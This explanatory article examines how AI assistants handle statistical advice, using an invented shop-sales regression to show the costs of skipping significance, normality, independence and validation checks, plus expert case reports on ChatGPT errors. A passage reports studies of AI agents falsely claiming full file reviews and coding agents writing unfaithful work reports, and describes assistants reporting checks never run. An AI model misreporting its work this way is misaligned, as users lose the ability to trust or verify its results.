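# How reliable is statistical advice from AI assistants? Fluent answers and the checks they leave out

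## What a checked statistical answer contains

An AI assistant is a conversational tool, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions in text and may also run code. People with no statistician at hand ask assistants which method suits their data, how to run it and what the output means. Brown and Spillias, in *Prompting large language models for quality ecological statistics*, report that most researchers now use language models (the programs behind these assistants) in their work, and that many ask them for statistical advice and code.

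A statistical method returns a number whether or not its assumptions hold. A complete answer to a question about data therefore includes a procedure and diagnostics, which are computed checks of those assumptions.

### The shop owner's question

In this invented example, a shop owner has 30 months of sales figures, along with monthly values for ten quantities that might help predict sales: advertising spend, average price, discount coupons, opening days, website visits, temperature, rainfall, public holidays, a competitor's prices and the local unemployment rate. The owner asks an assistant how to forecast next month's sales. The assistant tells the owner first to fit a multiple regression of sales on the ten predictors, then to look at R-squared to see how well the model fits and at the coefficients to see what drives sales, and finally to put next month's values into the equation to get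 the forecast.

The reply leaves out three checks, although everything in it is true and a textbook chapter could open the same way. To see where the checks belong, the reader needs to know what each step produces.

Regression fits a straight-line formula to data. Nau (2014), in *Notes on linear regression analysis*, writes the formula as

Ŷ = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + b₁₀X₁₀

where Ŷ is predicted sales and the X's are the ten predictors. The number b₀ is a constant. Each of the others is a coefficient, which tells the owner how much predicted sales change when one predictor rises by one unit and the rest stay put. Software picks the eleven b's that make the squared gaps between predicted and actual sales add up to as little as possible. The formula is stricter than it looks. As Nau stresses, it is not enough that advertising has some sort of effect on sales: an extra dollar of it must add the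 same amount in a dead February as in December, whatever the other predictors are doing.

Suppose the coefficient for advertising is 1.8, so that each extra dollar of advertising goes with $1.80 of extra sales. An owner who follows the reply stops there, and perhaps doubles the budget. But a different 30 months from the same shop would have produced a different coefficient. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value because of this variation. If it is 1.2 here, the estimate is only one and a half standard errors from zero. The 95% confidence interval, the usual range of plausible values, then runs from about −0.7 to 4.3, so advertising might bring in four dollars of sales for each dollar spent, or nothing.

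The p-value expresses the same doubt as a probability. It is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect and the model's assumptions held. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (2016) gives a similar informal definition. For the advertising coefficient, the p-value is about 0.15, so a shop whose advertising did nothing would see an estimate at least this far from zero roughly one time in seven. The coefficient is therefore not significant by the common convention, which requires a p-value below 0.05.

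The first missing check, coefficient significance, belongs in the reply's second step, where the owner reads the coefficients. It takes no extra computing. In Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, the software's table for a model of US consumption lists the standard error and p-value beside each coefficient. The coefficient for income is 0.714, with a standard error of 0.042. The coefficient for industrial production is 0.046, with a standard error of 0.026 and a p-value of 0.078. A reader who looks only at the coefficients cannot tell that the one for income is estimated far more precisely relative to its size.

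A careful reply would also mention the limits of statistical significance. One of the statement's six principles, which the Association for Psychological Science lists for its readers, is that a business decision should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The statisticians' later *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* defends p-values as useful but adds that significance is not necessarily practical importance. The owner also should not delete every predictor just because its p-value is above 0.05. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos call that common habit invalid, partly because a significant predictor may not predict well. And a small p-value would not show that advertising causes sales. *Democratizing statistics* (Enríquez, Levine and Nguyen, 2025) describes a team that credits its social media spending for higher sales when seasonal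 demand lies behind both. The shop owner could make the same mistake, since he or she very likely advertises most before Christmas and has no predictor for the season.

The reply also relies on R-squared, the share of the month-to-month variation in sales that the formula accounts for, which runs from 0 to 1. It describes the 30 months that produced the formula, and it never falls when someone adds another predictor, useful or not. Adjusted R-squared corrects for the number of predictors. With ten predictors and 30 months, an R-squared of 0.80 becomes an adjusted value of about 0.69. Even a very high R-squared can be meaningless. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos regress the number of air passengers in Australia on rice production in Guinea and get an R-squared of 0.958, with a p-value too small for the software to print in full. The two series are unrelated, but both rose over the same years.

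The problem with that regression shows in its residuals. A residual is the difference between an observed value and the model's value for it. If the formula gives $41,000 for a month in which the shop took $38,500, the residual is −$2,500. In a sound model the residuals look like random scatter, but in the rice regression each one resembles the one before it, a pattern statisticians call autocorrelation. Penn State's *SLR Model Assumptions*, a lesson from a regression course, lists four conditions that residuals can show to be broken: the relationship is linear, the errors are independent of one another, they follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell shape), and their spread is the same throughout.

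The second missing check, on normality, comes after fitting the model and before using it. The owner plots the residuals, or runs a test on them, to see whether they are roughly bell-shaped. According to Penn State, tests on coefficients are fairly robust to non-normal errors, while prediction intervals are quite sensitive to them. A prediction interval is the range around a forecast within which the actual figure should fall, say, 95 times in 100. If the forecast is $42,000 and its standard error is $3,500, the interval runs from roughly $35,000 to $49,000. An owner deciding how much stock to buy needs that range more than the forecast alone, and occasional extreme months would make the range misleading. According to the same lesson, independence matters much more than normality, because even minor departures from it distort every test and interval. In monthly sales, one good month tends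 to follow another, so a reply that recommended a normality check but not one for autocorrelation would leave out the more important check.

The third missing check is validation, which measures a model's error on data that played no part in fitting it. It belongs just before the reply's last step. The owner fits the regression to the first 24 months, forecasts the remaining six, and compares the forecasts with the shop's actual sales. Residuals cannot replace this test because least squares chooses the coefficients to make them small. As Nau explains, residuals therefore run a little smaller than the true random variation, while errors on new data run a little larger. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos state that only performance on new data can settle how accurate a forecasting model is. Six months is a short test period, but the owner can get more from it by moving forward a month at a time and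 refitting before each forecast. It also helps to compare the model with a simple baseline, such as the sales of the same month a year earlier. The reply also doesn't mention that forecasting next month's sales requires rainfall and competitor's prices that are themselves unknown.

The owner asked for a forecast, so the most important omission is validation. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos describe the p-value column as of limited interest for forecasting. But the assistant also told the owner to read the coefficients for what drives sales, so significance matters too. A human consultant would probably have clarified the owner's goal first. Brown and Spillias observe that an experienced consultant asks about the study before answering, whereas an assistant answers immediately, usually sounding very certain, unless the user tells it to ask questions.

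### Four ways to fall short

The reply to the shop owner omits checks. An omitted check is a diagnostic that the question called for but the answer neither ran nor recommended. Deciding which diagnostics a question calls for requires judgement. If the owner had wanted only to test whether one predictor is related to sales, leaving out the normality check would have mattered little.

A reply can also recommend a check without running it. Suppose the assistant had ended by suggesting that the owner examine the residuals and test the model on recent months. That would complete the plan for an owner who knows how to do both, but one who doesn't would have no way to act on the advice and may well skip it, because they already have the numbers. With such people in mind, Enríquez and colleagues argue that an assistant should test the assumptions itself and report the results. In one of their imagined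 replies, the assistant says that the residuals follow a predictable pattern, names the test that detected it, explains that the relationship is probably curved, and offers to fit a more flexible model.

An ignored diagnostic, where a check fails and the analysis continues as if it had passed, is worse than either. An assistant might test the shop's residuals for autocorrelation, print a p-value of 0.001, and two lines later give a prediction interval that is valid only if the residuals are not autocorrelated. Continuing after a failed check is not always an error, though. In their model of US consumption, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos find autocorrelation with a p-value of 0.042, which fails the check at the usual 5% level. They keep the model and explain that the autocorrelation is too weak to noticeably affect the forecasts, which shows the reader that they did not overlook the result.

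Finally, an assistant may report a check that never took place. The best measurements come from research outside statistics. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, each small enough to read in full, and compared the final reports with logs of what the models had opened. A file counted as read if the model had opened even one line of it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, at least one file went unread, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading. Most of the misleading reports stated that the review was complete, and the rest did not mention the unread files. Runs with a false claim of full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as runs that covered every file.

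The researchers designed those tasks to need a lot of reading, which may push the figure up. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found a lower rate in ordinary work. Of the 435 reports they examined from real programming sessions, 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Neither figure is specific to statistical checks, but "the residuals look normal" is the same kind of claim as "I reviewed all the files", and a user who sees only the report is no better able to check it.

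Any of these failings can cause a silent error, a plausible but wrong result delivered with no sign that anything failed. The shop's model may still forecast well even though nobody validated it, but the owner has no grounds yet for thinking so.

### Advice, code and agents

An assistant's possible failings depend on what it can do. One that gives text-only advice works from the user's description of the data and runs no analysis, so it typically fails by omitting a check or leaving it for the user to perform. It can ignore a failed diagnostic only if the user pastes one in, and any statement that it has tested the data is false. Its advice about checks can also be wrong. In *ChatGPT experiment log pt. 1* (2023), a blogger with statistical training quotes advice to switch to another measure of correlation when the data are not normally distributed, and objects that interpreting the ordinary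 measure does not require normality. That was an early model, but the example shows how a reply can mention normality and still mislead.

Many assistants can now take an uploaded file, write and run code, and explain the output. Ruta, Gaidici and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT for Univariate Statistics*, studied ChatGPT working this way on health care data. Once an assistant runs code, it can ignore a check that fails, so all four shortfalls become possible. But if the owner uploads the sales file, the assistant can compute the standard errors, plot the residuals and hold back six months of data in the same session, and the owner can open the code to see whether it did.

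An agent is an assistant that carries out a whole analysis by itself, writing and running code over many steps. *Fisher-R1* (2026), a project that trains agents to test hypotheses, includes a benchmark that gives the agent only a scientific question and a data file. The agent must choose the method, run the analysis in R, and return a p-value and a decision. An agent can have all four failings too, and they are harder to spot because the user may read only a short report that rests on dozens of small choices. Agents do correct some of their own mistakes. Brown and Spillias cite a study in which letting an agent run and debug its code cut syntax errors to less than a third. But a program that skips validation doesn't crash, so debugging gives the agent no reason to add it.

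Several kinds of evidence help show how often this happens. An expert's case report can show in detail how one answer went wrong, but not how often answers go wrong. Tests against known correct answers give an error rate, though only for the questions their designers chose. Benchmarks extend this to whole analyses, but often score the final result more closely than the checks behind it. Repeated runs on the same data show how much a conclusion depends on chance. Researchers can also give an assistant data with no pattern and see how readily it finds one anyway. Studies of users are the only way to learn whether people notice a missing check. To learn why assistants skip checks, and what gets them to do the checks, researchers have to change one thing at a time and compare the results.

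## What statistical theory says each missing check costs

The harm from missing checks is easiest to calculate in the worst case. Suppose none of the shop's ten predictors is related to sales, which vary at random around a fixed average. Statisticians call such predictors noise. The owner does not know that the predictors are noise and follows the assistant's reply step by step.

### Ten predictors that predict nothing

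The owner looks at R-squared first. For noise predictors, its expected value is

k / (n − 1) = 10 / 29 ≈ 0.34

where k is the number of predictors and n the number of months. The reasoning is geometric. After the owner subtracts the average, 30 monthly figures can still vary in 29 independent directions, and random variation spreads evenly over all of them. Each predictor lets least squares match the sales figures along one more direction, so ten useless predictors account for ten twenty-ninths of the variation. With 29 of them the fit would be perfect. And 0.34 is only the average: about one noise data set in twenty would give an R-squared above 0.55, which many owners would take for a decent model.

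Adjusted R-squared averages zero here, so it corrects this fault, but it does little to prevent adding useless predictors one at a time. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, shows that it rises whenever the new predictor's F statistic exceeds 1, meaning the coefficient is more than one standard error from zero. Significance at the 5% level requires an F of about 4. A noise predictor's F exceeds 1 about one time in three, so an owner who keeps adding columns as long as adjusted R-squared improves will end up with noise predictors in the model.

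Next come the coefficients. An owner who skips the significance check reads all ten as things that drive sales, and all ten readings are wrong. An owner who does look at the p-values is better off, but not safe. Each noise coefficient has a 95% chance of a p-value above 0.05. If the ten tests are roughly independent, the chance that all of them stay above it is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.60. The chance of at least one false "driver" is therefore

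1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A stricter threshold of 0.005, which is 0.05 divided by the number of tests, brings the chance of at least one false alarm across the ten tests back to about 5%, but makes real effects harder to detect. The overall F-test, which most software prints under the coefficient table, is a single test of whether all ten true coefficients could be zero, and it also has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

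Finally the owner makes the forecast, and here the missing validation matters. Write σ² for the variance of the noise and p for the number of fitted parameters, which is 11: ten coefficients and the constant. The expected average squared error is

on the 30 fitted months: σ²(1 − p/n) = σ²(1 − 11/30) ≈ 0.63σ²

on new outcomes at the same predictor values: σ²(1 + p/n) = σ²(1 + 11/30) ≈ 1.37σ²

Each parameter lets the formula follow one thirtieth of the noise, which lowers the error in the fitted months. If the same 30 months could be repeated with the same prices, weather and advertising but new noise, having followed the old noise would raise the error by exactly the same amount. The error on new outcomes is therefore more than double the error the owner can see. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) gives the gap between the two as 2σ²p/n. This gap is called optimism, a term that *Predictive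 Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) takes from the statistician Bradley Efron. The gap would be the same even if all ten predictors were excellent.

The error is larger still for next month, because its prices and weather will differ from those of the old months. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) derives a squared error of σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) when the predictors are normally distributed and their values are new, or about 1.61σ² for the shop. If sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of $4,000, the regression misses by about $3,200 in a typical fitted month and by about $5,100 in a typical new one. An owner who ignored all ten predictors and always forecast the average would miss by about $4,100. The regression therefore predicts new months less accurately than the average does, although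 its residuals make it look like an improvement.

Validation would reveal this, and one form, leave-one-out cross-validation, takes very little computation. It predicts each month from a model fitted to all the others. Ding shows that least squares doesn't require refitting the model 30 times, because dividing each residual from the original fit by one minus that month's leverage gives the same prediction error. Leverage is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual the month's predictor values are. It averages p/n, here 0.37, so a typical residual grows by a factor of about 1.6. The average squared error is then about 1.58σ², close to the true 1.61σ².

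That shortcut relies on the months being independent. If they aren't, the owner needs the test described earlier, in which the model is fitted only to past data. With so few months, this test somewhat overstates the final model's error, because eleven parameters fitted to 24 months give an expected error of 1.92σ², compared with 1.61σ² for the final model. The result is also very unstable because it averages only six squared errors, and the standard deviation of that average is more than half its size. Six months can reveal that a model fails badly, but they are too few to distinguish a fair model from a good one.

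### Freedman's demonstration

An owner who has seen ten p-values will be tempted to drop the predictors that look useless and rerun the regression. The statistician David Freedman showed the effect of this procedure on random data in *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (1983). He generated 100 rows of random numbers, with 50 predictors and an outcome unrelated to any of them. He then fitted a regression, kept the predictors with p-values below 0.25, and fitted a second regression to those alone, using the same rows.

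Freedman repeated this ten times. The blogger Alexej repeated it 1,000 times in *Freedman's paradox* (2017). In the first regressions, R-squared averaged 0.50, as theory predicts for 50 noise predictors in 100 rows. The overall F-test gave no evidence of a relationship on average, with a mean F of 1.05 and a mean p-value of 0.50. After screening, the mean F was 3.28 and the mean p-value 0.011. A reader who saw only the second regression would conclude that the predictors as a group were clearly related to the outcome.

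R-squared fell to 0.31 in the second round, but it was still too high. A 25% screen keeps about 12 or 13 of 50 noise predictors, and that many chosen in advance would produce an R-squared of about 0.13. The excess comes from keeping the predictors that happened to fit. The p-values in the second table are calculated as if the predictors had been chosen before anyone saw the data, when in fact they were chosen using the data. Freedman warned that in a world of many unrelated variables, uncritical use of standard methods produces "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power".

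*Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2009) tested a case closer to the shop's, with 40 rows and 20 noise predictors. The study used stepwise selection, which automatically adds and removes predictors according to their p-values, with the software's default threshold of 0.15. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value of zero 41.9% of the time. At a threshold of 0.05 the figure would be 0%, because a predictor then stays in the model only if its interval excludes zero.

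Stepwise selection also distorts estimates of real effects. When Lukacs and colleagues gave one predictor a weak true coefficient of 0.05, the estimate after stepwise selection averaged 0.168, because the procedure kept the predictor mainly in data sets where its estimated coefficient was too large. If advertising has a small real effect on the shop's sales, an owner who screens predictors will tend either to miss it or to estimate it at several times its true size. The researchers recommend averaging over many candidate models instead of picking one. Their averaged intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, although the estimate of the weak coefficient was then too small, at 0.031. They stress that stepwise selection is only an example, and that most methods of choosing one best model from a small sample would cause similar problems.

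In *The problem of underestimating the residual error variance in forward stepwise regression*, Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992; a different Freedman) say a sample is small enough to be a practical concern once there is one variable for every four observations. The shop is past that point, with one for every three.

Resampling methods such as the bootstrap, which re-estimate uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the same data, may not help when there are many variables, according to *On the Impact of Variable Selection in Fitting Regression Equations*. The econometrician's essay *Statistics and Artificial Intelligence* points out that if an analyst changes the form of an equation to fit the sample better, its t and F statistics are no longer valid, even if the analyst made the changes only in their head.

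So a reply that told the owner to check significance, drop the predictors that fail and refit would include one more check than the original reply but could mislead the owner more. The remedy is to test the reduced model on months not used in the screening. On those months, noise predictors predict no better than the plain average, whatever their p-values were.

### What normality protects

The normality assumption applies to the errors, which the owner can estimate only from the residuals, and not to raw columns such as sales or advertising. Suppose the shop takes about $40,000 in an ordinary month and $70,000 in December. A histogram of sales will have a long right tail, but the residuals may still be bell-shaped if the public-holiday predictor accounts for December.

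The confusion is common. *ChatGPT experiment log pt. 1* criticises it in a chatbot's answer, but it also appears in the research literature, where *Statistical Assumptions of Substantive Analyses Across the General Linear Model* warns that highly skewed variables distort significance tests in regression. The warning is partly right, because a skewed predictor contains a few extreme values, and if one of them coincides with an extreme outcome, that single point can pull the whole regression line towards it. The owner should look for such points, but transforming every skewed column can make a straight relationship curved.

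To measure how much non-normal errors harm the test of a coefficient, Knief and Forstmeier (2021), in *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils*, simulated regressions with ten distributions, several of them drastically non-normal, in all 100 pairings of predictor and outcome. There was never a real effect, so 5% of the tests should have come out significant. Across the 100 pairings, the rate ranged from 4.4% to 5.2% with 1,000 observations and from 3.7% to 5.8% with 100. Serious errors appeared only with 10 observations, and even then only four pairings gave clearly inflated rates, of 8.6% to 11%. All four combined distributions with extreme values.

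Very small p-values were less trustworthy. When predictor and outcome both came from the most skewed distribution, p-values around one in ten billion occurred in about one in a thousand data sets of 100 observations. An owner who sees such a p-value should check for an outlier before trusting it.

Large samples protect coefficient tests against non-normal data because a coefficient is a weighted sum of all the outcomes. The central limit theorem says that a sum of many independent quantities is close to normal even if the quantities aren't, as long as a few of them don't dominate. Thirty months of data usually give a fair amount of this protection, while ten give little.

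The error in a forecast for next month, however, comes from both the uncertainty in the estimated formula and next month's own deviation. More data reduces the first but not the second. Next month's deviation is a single draw, so nothing averages it out, and the shape of its distribution matters however many months of data the owner has collected. Knief and Forstmeier, who are otherwise relaxed about normality, agree that a valid prediction interval requires it.

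Suppose sales fall slightly short of the forecast in most months and exceed it by a lot in a few, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the forecast. An owner who stocks up to its upper limit expects to run out in 2.5% of months but actually runs out in 5.2%. With a 99% interval, the owner expects to run out in 0.5% of months but does so in 2.8%. Sales never fall below the lower limit of either interval, so both overstate the risk of very low sales and understate the risk of running out. Even ten thousand months of data would not change these figures.

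### The dispute over tests and thresholds

Statisticians disagree about whether an answer should recommend a normality check. Knief and Forstmeier quote both extremes. In their textbook, Andrew Gelman and Jennifer Hill call normality generally the least important regression assumption and do not recommend checking residuals for it. Jason Osborne and Elaine Waters place it first among four assumptions that researchers should always test.

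Formal normality tests, of which Shapiro–Wilk is the best known, tend to miss large departures from normality in small samples and flag trivial ones in large samples. Shatz (2023) demonstrates both problems in *Assumption-checking rather than (just) testing*. Three samples of 30 observations, one noisy, one skewed and one with two humps, all passed. In a second demonstration, the samples came closer to a normal distribution as they grew from 50 to 500 to 5,000 observations, yet the p-value dropped from above 0.05 to 0.044 and then to below 0.001. The shop has only 30 months of data, so the owner could learn very little from a pass. Shatz recommends using a plot to judge how far the residuals depart from normality and in what way, and keeping formal tests for supporting uses such as sorting through hundreds of models.

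A second objection is to using the result to choose the next test. A common recipe for comparing two groups is to test for normality, use the t-test if the data pass, and otherwise use the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks. Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, drew both groups from one skewed population, so every significant difference was a false positive. With 30 observations per group, the t-test gave a significant result for 61% of the sample pairs whose residuals had passed a Shapiro–Wilk test at the 5% level, compared with 4.7% when there was no preliminary test. This happens because samples from a skewed population rarely look normal, and the few that do are unusual in ways that also make a false positive more likely.

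That alarming 61% describes a rare event, because most of the skewed samples failed the normality test and went on to the rank test, which performed well. For the whole two-stage procedure, Rochon and colleagues found false-positive rates between 4.7% and 5.6% in all their set-ups, and they concluded that preliminary testing is at worst unnecessary. But the procedure can reduce power, the chance of detecting a real difference. With 30 observations per group from two skewed populations that did differ, the t-test alone found the difference 72% of the time, and the two-stage procedure found it 61% of the time.

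Knief and Forstmeier have the stronger evidence of harm, because they looked at what happens when an analyst worried about non-normal data switches to a more specialised model. They fitted Poisson regression, a method for counts, to five kinds of non-normal data that violated its assumptions. False-positive rates ranged from 0 to 55%, while ordinary regression on the same data stayed close to 5%. An assistant that notices non-normal data and confidently recommends a specialised model can therefore leave its user worse off than one that never mentions normality. The problem is skipping the new model's diagnostics, and suitable corrections lowered the false-positive rate.

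*Robust statistical methods and the credibility movement of psychological science*, by contrast, argues that violations are common in practice and that ordinary least squares does not reliably withstand them. It cites a survey of 440 educational and psychological measures, almost all of them significantly non-normal. The survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because it examined the distributions of the measures themselves, which can be skewed even when the residuals are not. False positives are not the only concern, though, since methods that resist outliers can estimate an effect more precisely when errors have heavy tails. The simulations are still the better evidence on the narrower question of whether leaving out a normality test makes a coefficient's p-value untrustworthy. It rarely does in a reasonably large sample without extreme points.

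The American Statistical Association's statement warned against relying on a significance threshold alone. Nearly identical estimates can fall on opposite sides of it. Suppose two shops estimate the effect of advertising with a standard error of 0.9, and one gets a coefficient of 1.8 and the other 1.9. With 30 months of data and ten predictors, the p-values are about 0.06 and just under 0.05. An adviser who relies on a 0.05 threshold would tell the first owner that advertising doesn't matter and the second that it does. Researchers also often confuse statistical significance with practical importance. Ziliak and McCloskey (2004) surveyed 182 economics papers that used regression and found that 70% did not distinguish statistical significance from economic importance.

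Defenders of p-values answer that analysts need an agreed way to tell signal from noise, and the ten noise predictors support their case. The critics also want the owner to see more than the coefficients, but they would replace the word "significant" with the estimate and its uncertainty. For the original advertising coefficient, that means an interval from −0.7 to 4.3. An answer that gives this interval loses nothing of value by not mentioning 0.05, but leaving out the standard error costs the owner money.

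### Observations that are not independent

Shatz notes that the usual residual plots are not expected to detect dependence between observations, such as when several data points come from the same person. Knief and Forstmeier call independence probably the riskiest assumption to violate, because the analyst then overestimates how much evidence the data contain.

Suppose the shop belongs to a chain of 50, and head office asks 20 customers in each shop to rate the service. It now has 1,000 ratings. Customers of one shop meet the same staff and the same queues, so their ratings resemble each other slightly. Let m be the number of customers per shop and r the correlation between two customers of the same shop, here 0.05, which is too small to notice in any plot. The design effect, a formula from survey statistics, is

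1 + (m − 1)r = 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

Each rating partly repeats the other 19 from its shop, and r measures how much. The true variance of the average rating is 1.95 times what software reports if it treats the ratings as independent, so the reported standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is too small by a factor of about 1.4. The 1,000 ratings carry as much information about the average as 513 independent ones, and a test at the 5% level that uses the reported standard error gives false positives about 16% of the time. The same factor applies to the standard error of the coefficient for any predictor that has one value per shop, such as floor area. For predictors that vary among customers within each shop, such as age, the understatement is usually smaller.

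More data can make this worse. With 200 customers per shop, the design effect is 10.95. Head office has ten times as many ratings, but each shop's ratings are now equivalent to those of only about 18 independent customers, up from about 10, and that number can never exceed 20, however many customers answer. The reported standard errors shrink as if all the ratings were independent, and the false-positive rate rises to about 55%.

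Knief and Forstmeier describe an extreme case in which a butterfly lands on one kind of plant and lays 50 eggs, then lands on another kind and lays 50 more. Counting each egg as a separate choice gives an interval of 40% to 60% for how often the butterfly chooses the first plant. But the butterfly landed only twice, and counting landings gives an interval of 1% to 99%. Here r is 1 and the design effect is 50, so the 100 eggs provide only as much information as two independent choices.

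The owner of the single shop has the same problem over time. If each month's deviation has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous month's, and the correlation fades steadily as the months get further apart, 30 months give about as much information about average sales as 16 independent ones. An assistant cannot always discover such structure from the numbers. A column of 1,000 ratings looks the same whether it came from 50 shops or from 1,000, so unless the file has a column for the shop, the assistant can find out only by asking how the data were collected. Once the grouping is known, Knief and Forstmeier recommend a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows each group its own random shift up or down.

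### Which omissions are serious

The harm from skipping a check depends on the size of the data set and what the user wants from it. The table shows what the formulas for noise predictors give for the shop and two variations on it. Squared errors are expressed as multiples of the noise variance.

| Data | Expected R-squared | Error on fitted data | Error on new outcomes, same predictor values | Chance of at least one p below 0.05 |
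|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 predictors, 30 rows | 0.34 | 0.63 | 1.37 | 40% |
| 2 predictors, 30 rows | 0.07 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 10% |
| 10 predictors, 300 rows | 0.03 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 40% |

With 300 rows and the same ten predictors, the fitted error is only slightly optimistic, but the 40% stays the same. Missing validation is therefore the worst of the three omissions when a forecast uses few rows and many predictors, and the shop owner's case is severe. With 300 rows, the reason to validate is that next year may not resemble the years in the data, though all of these formulas assume it will.

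A missing standard error or p-value is serious when somebody will act on a coefficient, as the owner would by doubling the advertising budget. How useful the p-value is depends on how the predictor was chosen. If the owner had asked about advertising alone, before looking at any results, one p-value would be a fair guide to how easily chance alone could produce such a result. But if advertising was selected from ten candidates using the same 30 months of data, its p-value is nearly useless, and reporting it without mentioning the search may do more harm than omitting it.

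Omitting a normality check is often harmless. It makes almost no difference when a researcher tests one coefficient on 500 independent rows with no extreme values. The omission becomes serious when the user needs a limit rather than an average, when the sample is very small, or when there are outliers in both predictor and outcome. Omitting an independence check is dangerous in more situations, especially with large grouped data sets, where tiny p-values make the conclusions look most reliable.

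Human analysts skip these checks too, or at least do not report them. Shatz cites a review suggesting that fewer than a quarter of studies in fields such as linguistics, psychology and education report any checks of assumptions. He also cites a study of psychology papers that used linear regression, which found that 2% of the papers were transparent and correct about how they had checked assumptions, and another 6% were transparent but wrong.

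## Case reports by experts who questioned chatbots

Much of the early evidence about assistants' statistical advice comes from experts who asked a chatbot a question, published its answer and explained what was wrong with it. The detail in these reports helps readers recognise the same failures elsewhere. But the reports do not show how common the failures are, because the experts chose the questions and may not have written up correct answers. They also cannot show whether a newer model would repeat the mistakes. Companies have since replaced the models in the reports from 2023 and early 2024, so those reports are now mainly of historical interest.

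### Reports from 2023 and 2024

Matloff (2023), in *Like College Students, ChatGPT Finds Statistics Difficult*, asked ChatGPT how to tell which predictors in a linear regression are important. ChatGPT began by answering that a predictor whose p-value falls below a level such as 0.05 "can be considered important". Matloff, a founding member of the statistics department at the University of California, Davis, concluded that the program failed to distinguish statistical from practical significance. In the shop's regression, website visits might have a tiny p-value but a coefficient of $0.02, so a thousand extra visits would go with only $20 of extra sales. An owner who ranked predictors by p-value could still put visits first. The reply in the shop example had the opposite fault, because it directed the owner to the coefficients without their uncertainty.

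Matloff also asked how a poll can be accurate when it reaches such a small part of the population. ChatGPT recommended larger samples and described how pollsters match a sample to the population's make-up, but never explained why a small sample can be enough. The margin of error depends almost entirely on how many people the pollster asks. With 1,200 people, it is about three percentage points whether the population is a large city or a whole country. When asked about interaction terms, which let the effect of one predictor depend on the value of another, ChatGPT gave the circular answer that they represent the effect of the interaction.

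ChatGPT's errors on the homework problems were less visible. One problem asked for the variance of the product of three independent yes-or-no variables with probabilities p, q and r. The product is 1 only when all three variables are 1, so it is a yes-or-no variable with probability pqr, and its variance is pqr(1 − pqr). ChatGPT started sensibly but then misapplied a rule. It also wrote a simulation of passengers waiting for buses that looked impressive at a glance but ended by dividing one wrong quantity by another. Anyone who ran it without knowing the theory would have got a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

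*ChatGPT experiment log pt. 1*, a blog post from September 2023, began by asking ChatGPT a deliberately vague question about how to analyse two continuous variables. ChatGPT suggested, among other things, considering the Mann–Whitney or Kruskal–Wallis test if the data were not normal. Both tests compare groups, and the question mentioned no groups, so neither test could replace any other method on the list. A business owner who wanted to relate advertising to sales, and who saw a skewed histogram, would have to split one of the variables into categories to follow this advice, and that would answer a different question.

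The same log contains an example of omitted checks, although the blogger does not present it as one. Asked how to predict one variable from another, ChatGPT supplied Python code that fitted a line, printed the coefficients and p-values, and made a prediction. The code plotted no residuals and held back no data, and it made a prediction for a value of 6 although the sample data ran only from 1 to 5. The blogger, judging it as a programming lesson, called it "pretty spectacular". Asked next how to know whether linear regression suits a data set, ChatGPT listed ten considerations, including linearity, constant spread, independence and normality of the residuals, and a rule of thumb of 20 observations per predictor, by which the shop would need 200 months of data. The list did not mention testing the model on new data. ChatGPT could produce nearly all the checks when asked, but it left them out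 of the answer that told a beginner what to do.

A larger set of questions from the same month shows a similar pattern. Ordak (2023), in *ChatGPT's Skills in Statistical Analysis Using the Example of Allergology*, put 40 questions about allergy patients to ChatGPT-3.5 and judged about half the answers wrong, many because they ignored a test's assumptions. When a question already contained the result of a statistical diagnostic, ChatGPT usually interpreted it correctly. For instance, when a user had found a significant difference between the groups' variances but thought no correction was necessary, ChatGPT said that one was. It also warned that 100 patients were too few for 20 predictors. But when a user asked only whether disease severity could be predicted from age and a blood count, ChatGPT did not mention that the two predictors might be correlated.

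In one question, 50 asthma patients had rated their cough as weak, moderate or strong on five occasions. Ordak wanted the Friedman test, which ranks each patient's ratings against one another. Asked three times, ChatGPT first recommended a repeated-measures analysis of variance. The second time it named a chi-squared test, withdrew it because that test requires independent observations, and offered the McNemar test, which was also unsuitable. The third time it recommended the chi-squared test for independence. A user who took that advice would treat 250 ratings from 50 people as if they came from 250 people, the same mistake that inflated the evidence in the example of the 50 shops.

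Ordak mainly advises users to check a test's assumptions before applying it and to include details such as sample size and measurement scale in the question. This advice is sound, but users who know the least statistics will find it hardest to follow, because knowing which details matter is already a good part of solving the problem. For example, a researcher has to know that an ordinal scale affects the choice of test.

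For *Are ChatGPT and Copilot Reliable for Health Education on Statistical Testing?*, Rovetta and Mansournia asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Microsoft's Copilot to explain p-values and confidence intervals in late February and early March 2024. ChatGPT's definition of the p-value omitted the condition that the statistical model's assumptions must hold, an omission the researchers consider the main cause of errors. ChatGPT also described the confidence level as the probability that the interval will contain the true value, but a calculated interval either contains that value or does not. The 95% describes how often the method produces intervals that contain the true value over many samples, as ChatGPT correctly explained in its next sentence. Copilot wrongly described the interval as a range where the estimate should fall if someone repeated the study. Even in ideal conditions, a repeated estimate falls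 inside the first study's 95% interval only about 83% of the time.

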